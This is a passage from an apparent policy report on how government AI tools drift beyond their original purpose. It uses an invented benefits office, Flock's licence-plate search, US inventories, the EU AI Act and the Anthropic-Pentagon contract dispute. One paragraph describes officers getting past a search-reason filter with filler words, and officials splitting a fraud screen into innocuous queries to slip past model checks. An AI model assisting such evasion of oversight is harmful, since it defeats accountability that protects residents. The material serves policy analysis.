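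Using a model also creates new records. A caseworker might ask whether a man's depression explains why he missed two appointments, and the question and answer may stay in a log held by the office or its supplier. The log can contain health details and passing suspicions that the caseworker would not put in the official file. Managers could also search it to monitor staff. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* objects that the public cannot see how the models behind government tools store and process data about officials and residents. One of the British tools it describes, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

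A model trained on an agency's data may carry what it learned into other tasks. For example, a model trained on old fraud investigations learns whom investigators chose to examine as well as who had cheated. If another department uses it to decide which families to visit, it may repeat the investigators' choices about whom to suspect. The *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue of risks from IBM, warns that a model can expose personal data from its training in its answers, and that reusing a model without understanding its original data and design can lead to unexpected behaviour. Many government tools don't carry this risk for agency data. FedScoop reports, for instance, that the commercial language models that sort public tips for ICE were not trained on the agency's data.

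An agent is a model that can carry out steps itself, such as sending letters or changing records. If an assistant finds a discrepancy, an official must still decide what to do, but an agent with access to the payment system could stop the payment. Even ordinary automated alerts leave people little time to think. Flock Safety, a US company that runs licence-plate cameras, sends armed officers alerts within seconds of a match. According to The Flaw, one driver was arrested after such an alert and settled with the officer for $35,000.

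A supplier can also add abilities to a model after an office has signed the contract. If an update lets a text model analyse images, staff can use it to search years of scanned letters and photographs, although nobody in the office asked for that ability.

### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office buys an AI assistant to summarise claimants' files. The law lets staff investigate a claim and look up the claimant's tax record if they have reason to doubt the claim, but not screen everyone.

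The summaries save time and staff like them. A manager under pressure to reduce fraud adds a sentence to the standing instruction that asks the assistant to note any inconsistencies in a file. A few months later the manager asks it for a fraud rating from one to ten. The IT team then runs the assistant over all the files, connects it to the tax records and finally lets it suspend payments.

| Step | With a conventional database | With the assistant |
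|---|---|---|
| **Note contradictions in a doubtful claim** | No new law, as staff read the file | One added sentence |
| **Rate every claimant for fraud** | New law and new software | An edited instruction and an overnight run |
| **Compare everyone with tax records** | New law and a link between two systems | A connector that uses the access staff already have |
| **Keep the ratings for later use** | New law and a new field in the database | A log that is on by default |
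| **Suspend payments automatically** | New law and changes to the payment system | Permission to change payment records |

The assistant needs the same legal authority as the database for each step, but it is easier to put to a new use. Screening everyone with the old database would have required a months-long project with a budget and probably a lawyer to check whether it was allowed. With the assistant, the office can have a working fraud screen before anyone asks whether it is allowed. A few older systems were nearly as easy to repurpose. The Home Office, for example, already had both the passport photos and the software to search them.

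Suppose the office has 1,000,000 claimants and 1% of them are committing fraud. The assistant flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants, but also 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Committing fraud** | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| **Honest** | 49,500 | 940,500 |

Only about 15% of the 58,500 flags are correct, for the same reason that most air passengers flagged by software were wrongly matched. If each flag takes two hours to check, checking them all would take roughly 70 people working full time for a year. For half the flags to be correct, the assistant could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of honest claimants.

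The office would not know these error rates, because it tested the assistant on summaries. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested SlimmeCheck on the one task it was built for, detecting welfare fraud. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the tool's developers found during testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship and people with non-Western nationalities. The city abandoned the tool after a series of bias audits. An assistant that staff gradually start using for fraud detection would probably never go through such testing, because officially there is no new system to test.

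Keeping the ratings is also a problem because an old rating can become a reason for a new one. ICE's Hurricane Score, which estimated whether people would abscond during their immigration cases, took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring them. As Mackler points out, closer supervision raised a person's score, which could justify even closer supervision.

### Licence-plate cameras that gained AI search

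Flock is an example of a supplier widening a system that police already had. It operates more than 120,000 plate readers across the United States, according to the civil liberties group ACLU (2026), and is best known for letting police track a vehicle by its plate.

In August 2025 Flock announced that it would let police search its records and images in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). *Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026) describes another tool, FreeForm, which finds vehicles and people by their appearance. Jay Stanley of the ACLU says that Flock has also linked its plate data to commercial data brokers and is turning its plate readers into video cameras.

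The largest change is still in testing. In August 2026, WIRED reported on OS Investigate, a Flock tool that can combine vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026) summarises its findings. The tool has ready-made prompts, which officers can edit. Nineteen of the prompts the reporters examined look for patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. One finds vehicles that visited at least three shops in three days. Another maps the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them.

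The reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They could not see the checks on the company's servers, so they could not tell which requests the finished product would refuse. Flock told WIRED that a small group of police partners was helping to develop the tool and that its features might change, but did not dispute the reporters' description.

This is function creep in Koops's sense, because a tool for finding a particular car is becoming one that suggests whom to suspect. The ACLU made the same point about an earlier Flock feature that looks for suspicious driving patterns. A town that approved cameras to find stolen cars may never have considered this use. The Next Web reports that several communities have reacted by cancelling or reconsidering their contracts.

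### Other systems put to new uses

The clearest case of a government AI system changing its purpose is Sfera, a facial recognition system that Moscow introduced in its metro to make paying for journeys easier. By 2022, according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts law enforcement and the intelligence services.

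Sania and colleagues compared six systems in democracies and autocracies, including Flock's cameras and a police platform in Xinjiang, China. They found that officials in both kinds of state had used civil administration data for policing, and that safeguards often depended on users following the rules. They advise developers to assume that governments may repurpose what they build. Their study cannot show how often government AI is used beyond its original purpose, because they chose systems used for surveillance or control and left the study of features that prevent abuse to later research.

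Their findings also show that a determined government can widen a system's use without a general-purpose model, though having one makes this easier. The Xinjiang platform uses advanced image analysis to gather data but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. Sfera needed only facial recognition and a government willing to use it against protesters.

Much less is known about intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, finds that they "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the AI can "likely" map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The wording is cautious because the researchers had to work from leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements. Their findings do not establish that any agency changed the purpose of a particular model. In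 Britain, the group's main example, the agencies are exempt from many of the rules that might reveal such a change.

### What official inventories record

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of federal AI uses, which should make changes of purpose easier to spot. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to track systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases, as the inventory grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The entries have no permanent identifiers and agencies often rename their systems, so the researchers matched entries by computer and by hand. They could track only 150 uses through all three years.

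In 2025, agencies again listed 272 AI uses that they had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. Of these, 44 were no longer in the top risk category, so the agencies did not have to answer questions about matters such as appeals and monitoring. Agencies had moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of them. The Department of Justice downgraded LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial search tool, although it described the tool's outputs in the same words as before.

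These are changes in how agencies described their systems, and a system's use can change while its description stays the same, or the reverse. The inventory is also weakest for the tools whose use can drift most easily. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies said they used Copilot, but the form for common commercial tools had no question about what data staff gave it or who checked the results. The government also dropped a question from the 2024 form about whether a system could act without direct human involvement, although AI agents were making that question more important.

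The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists several unexplained changes. ICE moved a tool that analyses licence plates from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted the entries about its safeguards, though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. According to the new version, a translation tool for immigration interviews had been live since June 2025, though the previous version had listed it as not yet deployed.

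ELITE, the Palantir app that helps ICE find people to arrest, is also in the inventory. According to Tech Policy Press, the department decided ELITE was not high-impact because its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. That reasoning would exempt almost any tool that produces leads, even if officers rarely consider anything else.

The public inventory leaves some tools out altogether. It listed 23 AI tools at ICE, but records that campaigners obtained in a lawsuit show that the agency was running about 42 in May 2024, according to Mackler. The same records show that the US immigration service extended a tool to the whole country before anyone had approved the required privacy assessment. The tool analyses asylum applications, flags some for extra scrutiny and looks for patterns among the lawyers and others who prepare them. This is good evidence that a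 tool's use can expand before the required review is complete, although in this case the tool may have had the same functions from the start and only its scale may have grown.

### Logs, refusals and slow adoption

Models could be easier to control than older systems, partly because software can log every request, whereas an official who opened a paper file often left no trace. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that reviews prompted by a tool that flags unusual searches have been associated with the arrests of several officers for alleged misuse. By the end of 2026 the company will require every police customer to use that tool and to enter a case code for each search, except in emergencies. It has also cut the default storage period for new data from 30 days to seven, though existing customers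 keep their current periods.

Logs have also helped outsiders discover misuse. According to the digital rights group EFF, they revealed more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus, although ICE had no formal agreement with Flock. This drift required only officers willing to do a favour, not AI. Without logs, it might have stayed hidden as long as the British passport searches did.

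But a log only helps if someone reads it and the entries are informative. The Institute for Justice (2026), a US legal group suing the city of Norfolk over its cameras, says reviews there cannot work because the auditors are understaffed. The ACLU notes that nobody has independently tested Flock's misuse detector, so the arrests do not show whether it catches 95% of offenders or 5%.

Software can also refuse requests. If an officer in California enters a blocked keyword, Flock's system returns no data, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. But the ACLU reports that officers got past an earlier filter by entering "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason for a search. A language model could check the meaning of a request, which would be harder to evade than a list of forbidden words. An official could still evade it by lying about the reason or splitting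 a fraud screen into many ordinary questions about individual files.

It is also reassuring that governments adopt technology slowly. FedScoop reports that most uses in the 2025 federal inventory were still in pilots or earlier stages, and Brookings finds that the pace varies widely between agencies. Agencies also retire tools, as ICE did with the Hurricane Score. Slow adoption gives legislators and regulators time to act on large new systems. It offers less protection against the gradual expansion of what staff do with assistants they already use every day, because a new instruction requires no new procurement. An agency that reports a pilot is also not necessarily being cautious. US guidance exempts limited pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, so an agency can avoid those safeguards by calling a working tool a pilot.

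### Where the comparison with databases breaks down

A database is dangerous mainly because of the records in it. A general-purpose model that has never had access to claimants' files can reveal little about them, so limits on collecting, sharing and keeping data still work when an office adopts such a model. If the assistant in the invented example had no access to the tax records, no instruction could make it search them.

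Errors are harder to predict in a model than in a database. When police search Eurodac, the system compares fingerprints much as it does for an asylum office. When an office gives a model a new task, the model's error rate changes and is usually unknown, and the wording of the request can also change the result. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer quoted by The Next Web, gives the example of an officer who tells a model to find criminal patterns instead of asking whether there are any.

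The same model may draft letters in one office and rank suspects in another, so it makes more sense to define a purpose for each use than for the model as a whole. Each definition would cover what the office has instructed the model to do, which data the model can reach, and what it may do with the result. In the benefits office, all three changed while the product and its name stayed the same.

Some changes are easier to reverse with a model than with a database. An administrator can delete an instruction or switch off a connector in a minute, whereas ICE could not be sure it had found every copy of the Medicaid files. But the ratings the assistant has already produced may remain in logs and case files, and an honest claimant whose payments it stopped may already have missed the rent.

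## Rules and contracts that could keep government AI to its purpose

The hypothetical benefits office turned a summarising tool into a fraud screen without buying anything, so a rule that applied only at purchase would not have covered any of the steps. A useful limit has to apply again when the use changes. It also has to withstand the pressures that weakened similar limits on databases, where officials reinterpreted some safeguards and legislators removed others.

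### Who decides what an AI system is for

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, many of them in policing, migration, border control and public benefits. A system's provider, usually the company that supplies it, has heavier duties than its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider's duties include managing risks, documenting how the system works and assessing whether it meets the Act's requirements.

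Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of this purpose as the use "intended by the provider" according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It serves much the same function as the purpose stated in a database's founding law, but a company writes it instead of a legislature.

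Rules based on a system's intended purpose suit a tool built for one task, such as Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck. They fit general-purpose systems badly, as Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. Some suppliers were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms to reduce their legal exposure.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system would be treated as high-risk if its supplier presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A supplier that forbade fraud screening in its contract but advertised the system to benefits offices for that purpose would still have the provider's duties. This is sensible, but the text published in May 2026 was a draft, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

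### When the user becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with function creep more directly than any other part of the Act. An organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*, online edition of the Act). The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of such a system sets its purpose by choosing what to do with it, and so may become its provider.

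If the benefits office's supplier had clearly excluded high-risk uses, the office would probably have become the provider of a high-risk system when the manager started using fraud ratings to decide whose payments to stop. It would then have had to document and assess a model it had not built. The database laws in the earlier cases imposed no comparable duty for new uses.

The office might get little help from the original supplier. Article 25 normally requires the supplier to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, and the EU has now made suppliers liable to fines if they refuse. But a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses has none of these duties. A careful office would then abandon the fraud screen, which may be the best outcome, but a careless one might carry on without the paperwork. It might not be fined for doing so, because each member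 state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

The rule also depends on someone noticing that the purpose has changed. An edited instruction is even easier to overlook than the British passport searches were. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which were still unfinished in June according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

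### Impact assessments

The EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most of the high-risk systems in Annex III could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what each assessment must cover, including how often the body will use the system, whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and how staff will oversee it. The body sends the results to the regulator that enforces the Act.

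Such an assessment would have helped with the 2024 changes to Eurodac. But the duty applies to the first use, and afterwards the body must update its assessment only if it "considers" that something has changed. An office that sees each new instruction as a small improvement may never reach that conclusion, which is the problem Koops described.

Legislators could instead have listed events that require a new assessment, such as connecting another data source, covering a new group of people or letting the system act without an official. Each usually requires an administrator to change a setting, so an office could detect it without judging whether the system's purpose had changed.

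A 2026 amendment lets public bodies copy relevant parts of their data protection assessments into the new assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an office could reuse an outdated assessment, as Swedish legislators did with phone metadata.

### A register with a closed section

Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. According to the AI Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the public should be able to consult the database free of charge. Under the European Commission's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, each provider's entry must include a reference that makes the system traceable. The American inventory lacks such a reference.

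The European Commission's *Article 49* puts police, migration and border systems in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries still state the intended purpose, but they leave out what data the system uses, how it works and what the impact assessments found. A regulator reading the register could see that a tool analyses case files but not that police had connected it to another database.

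Police have good reasons to keep some details secret, since criminals who knew what a system looked for could avoid it. This is a reason to hide search criteria from the public, but a weaker reason to leave impact assessments out of a register the public cannot see anyway. An EU police force could correctly register a tool like the British passport search without the public learning any more about it.

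The EU has also shortened the public entries for systems that fall under Annex III but that providers consider harmless enough to exempt. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the register. They must document those reasons and show them to regulators on request. The unexplained downgrades in the American inventory give outsiders reason to want fuller public explanations.

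### The national security exclusion

The EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act begins to apply to a military system if police start using it, but it does not apply to an intelligence service's use of a police system for national security.

A change of purpose can therefore remove the Act's protection instead of triggering it. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, national security is difficult to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. A terrorism investigation can involve both. The article adds that other laws or a future court ruling may limit the exclusion.

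In the Belgian passenger case, the CJEU could rule out general intelligence monitoring because the PNR Directive contained a closed list of purposes. The AI Act gives judges no such list to enforce against an intelligence service. Statewatch complains more broadly in *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* that the Act's exceptions leave police to judge whether their own experiments are legal.

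### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules a few days before many of them were due to start.

| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| **Annex III uses, such as policing and benefits** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
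| **AI in regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities** | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| **AI in the EU's large databases, if in service before 2 August 2027** | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

Legislators said they delayed Articles 25 and 27 until December 2027 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their regulators. This is a fair reason, since it is hard to comply with a rule whose details do not exist. But public bodies are adopting general-purpose models now, and by the time the articles apply, many offices will depend on uses that nobody assessed at the start.

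Systems already in use when the rules begin get more time to comply unless their design changes significantly. The original Act's preamble also mentioned changes of intended purpose, but the 2026 preamble mentions only design. If regulators follow the later wording, an authority could move an old high-risk tool from one kind of investigation to another and still have until August 2030 to comply. Most of the database cases involved this kind of change, in which a largely unchanged system was put to new uses.

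The amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives the EU's own border, asylum and police databases the longest deadline to comply with the AI Act. The shared biometric matching service should qualify because it is already running. Facial recognition in Eurodac may not arrive until 2028, which would be too late to qualify unless regulators treat it as part of the matching service. The people in these databases would benefit from early compliance more than most, because few of them can vote or easily go to court.

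The Omnibus also allows a new secondary use of personal data. Public bodies and other deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system and other data would not work. They must restrict reuse, withhold the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This is a reasonable trade-off, since the bias that made Amsterdam abandon SlimmeCheck would have been hard to find without data on citizenship and nationality.

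### Binding a trained model to a purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that purpose limitation should extend from data to the models trained on them. They argue that European law leaves a gap because the GDPR does not cover properly anonymised data. A company can therefore reuse an anonymised training set, or a model trained on it, for something the people concerned never agreed to.

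The project page *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* gives the example of psychiatric patients who let researchers use recordings of their speech to build a model that detects depression. Many would agree because they want to improve diagnosis. An employer could later use the same model to screen job applicants. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that offers software for spotting depressed applicants by their voice. Even if the patients' own data never leaked, their recordings would have helped an employer reject people with the same illness.

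*KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes a rule that would require developers to state a model's purposes in advance. Those purposes would have to be compatible with the ones for which the training data was collected. The limit on purpose would apply for the model's whole life, including after its developer passed it on.

The rules on Europol's research projects do not tie a trained model to the project's purpose. The proposal would strengthen them by adding this restriction, so a model trained to transcribe interviews could not become part of a tool for predicting suspects.

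The main objection is that the rule does not fit general-purpose models. Developers train them on text that people wrote for countless reasons, so no single purpose could be compatible with all of it. A strict version of the rule would ban these models, while a loose one would let a developer declare a purpose as broad as "assisting public administration". A long list of purposes also limits little, as Eurodac's ten purposes show.

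It would also restrict a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect customer data to train models and instead try to reuse data they already have. Some reuse is plainly good. For example, a crisis line might want to use the depression model to identify callers at risk, and many of the patients would probably approve. A compatibility test could allow this, but someone would have to apply it to each model and each new use.

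Enforcement would be difficult too. The abstract of a later version of the paper, carried by the Living Library, concedes that purpose limitation is "often impossible to enforce" for powerful models. Models are files, so stray copies would be as hard to trace as copies of the Medicaid data. The proposal would work best for narrow models that a public body trains on its own records, since a regulator would know who held the model and what it was for. For a general-purpose model, it makes more sense to set binding rules for each government use.

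### Purpose limits built into police software

Fantin and Vogiatzoglou propose "purpose limitation by design", which would make police software pause before using data in a way incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. Engineers could build this by attaching a purpose to every record and request, and comparing the two before an AI model reads any data. The EU's identity repository already tags each item of data with its origin.

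The database cases suggest two ways a software check could fail. German police were not labelling their records with how they had obtained them, so software would have had nothing to compare. A check can also fail if people enter false information, as the simulated infection in Mainz showed.

Kornweitz objects that a pause can harm the person waiting. That objection is serious for benefits but easier to answer for policing. Eurodac's rules let the verifying authority run an urgent search first and check it afterwards. A police AI model could work the same way if someone outside the investigation reviewed every emergency override.

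### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Suppliers can also limit what governments do with their models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to supply its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

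Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine the records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that if this was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

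The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another statute. At that point Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies but not on defence contracts. Neither interim ruling settled how far a supplier may restrict lawful government use.

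OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it would run the models in its own cloud with its safety filters. After criticism, it added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause that would let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also bar suppliers from training models on government data, so it would limit secondary uses by suppliers much more than those by the government.

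The department has a strong argument that the government, not a supplier, should decide which uses to allow. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a supplier with different values could impose restrictions that Anthropic's supporters would hate. A company might also withdraw a model in the middle of an operation. If a use is dangerous, a legislature should prohibit it for every supplier.

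But a contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. That would be strong protection under a statute as specific as the German toll ban, but much weaker under the US Privacy Act, with its flexible exception for routine uses. Officials can also reinterpret the law, as the IRS did with tax secrecy. Amodei's point about combining records resembles the reasoning of Germany's Constitutional Court in the hessenDATA case.

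Limits set by suppliers have worked before. Apple and Google's contact tracing interface ruled out a central list of contacts, and elected governments had to accept this because the two companies controlled nearly all phones. Anthropic lacked that leverage because the department could turn to a competitor the same day. A contract term is therefore a weak safeguard unless most capable suppliers insist on it or a law requires it. Enforcing it also creates a privacy problem, because a supplier can detect forbidden uses only if it can see some of what officials ask the AI.

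### Technical and institutional limits

Public bodies can set some limits without waiting for the AI Act or a supplier. Most of these limits have already been tried in some form, though often with databases or other kinds of AI.

| Limit | How it would work with a model | Closest trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate instances** | Each task gets its own setup, instructions and data | Separate EU databases | Lasted until legislators linked them |
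| **Narrow permissions** | The model can read only the files a task needs | User profiles in the EU search portal | Cannot tell whether a user deserves access |
| **Logs open to outsiders** | A regulator can see instructions and searches | Flock's search logs | Revealed more than 4,000 questionable searches, but only afterwards |
| **Published inventory** | The public can see each use and how it changes | US federal inventory | Incomplete and hard to follow |
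| **Expiry date** | A use ends unless someone renews it | French camera trial | Stopped the use until parliament revived it |
| **Deletion** | The office erases logs, ratings and copied data | Medicaid files at ICE | Copies survived |

Narrow permissions would have been the best protection for the benefits office's claimants. The assistant could screen everyone because it inherited its users' access to the tax records. The office could instead have given it access to one claimant's file at a time, and only after a caseworker had recorded a reason for doubt.

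A cap on how many files the assistant can open would also help. With a limit of 40 files a day for each member of staff, ordinary work would hardly suffer, but one manager would need 25,000 working days to screen a million claimants. This would restore some of the practical limits of searching by hand. The EU set no such cap on police identity checks under Article 20. A cap would have prevented ICE from requesting 1.28 million addresses at once.

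Another approach is to divide control between institutions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese system for identifying who is behind an AI agent, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities but not which agents they run. The State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym but not the person's name. Anyone who wants to trace an agent to its owner must therefore compel both bodies to disclose what they know, which leaves a record in each.

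The paper, some of whose authors work for bodies that run the system, accepts that the state can compel both agencies and that no mathematical barrier would stop it. It was written before the launch and reports no results. Luca also divided control, between the venue and the health office, but the authorities in Mainz needed only a plausible story to bypass the division. Splitting control works better if the second institution has its own reason to refuse, as a court or data protection regulator would.

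Giving outsiders access to logs requires a compromise, because the logs are also sensitive. A regulator could receive the standing instructions, the list of connected databases and the number of files opened each day, but not the conversations. A jump from 200 files a day to 50,000 would show that an office had begun screening everyone. The regulator could then ask for the full log. After a short period, the office could delete any logs the regulator had not requested.

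Expiry dates are easiest to enforce if software applies them. An administrator could set the link to the tax records to switch off after six months, and the office could renew it only after measuring how often the assistant flagged honest claimants. That would add the performance test that the French clause lacked.

Deletion is harder when an office has trained a model on its records, because erasing the records does not remove what the model learned. The office may have to delete the model too. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app developer Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. A public body that trains its own models could accept the same condition in advance, but it would need to keep a list of the records used to train each model.
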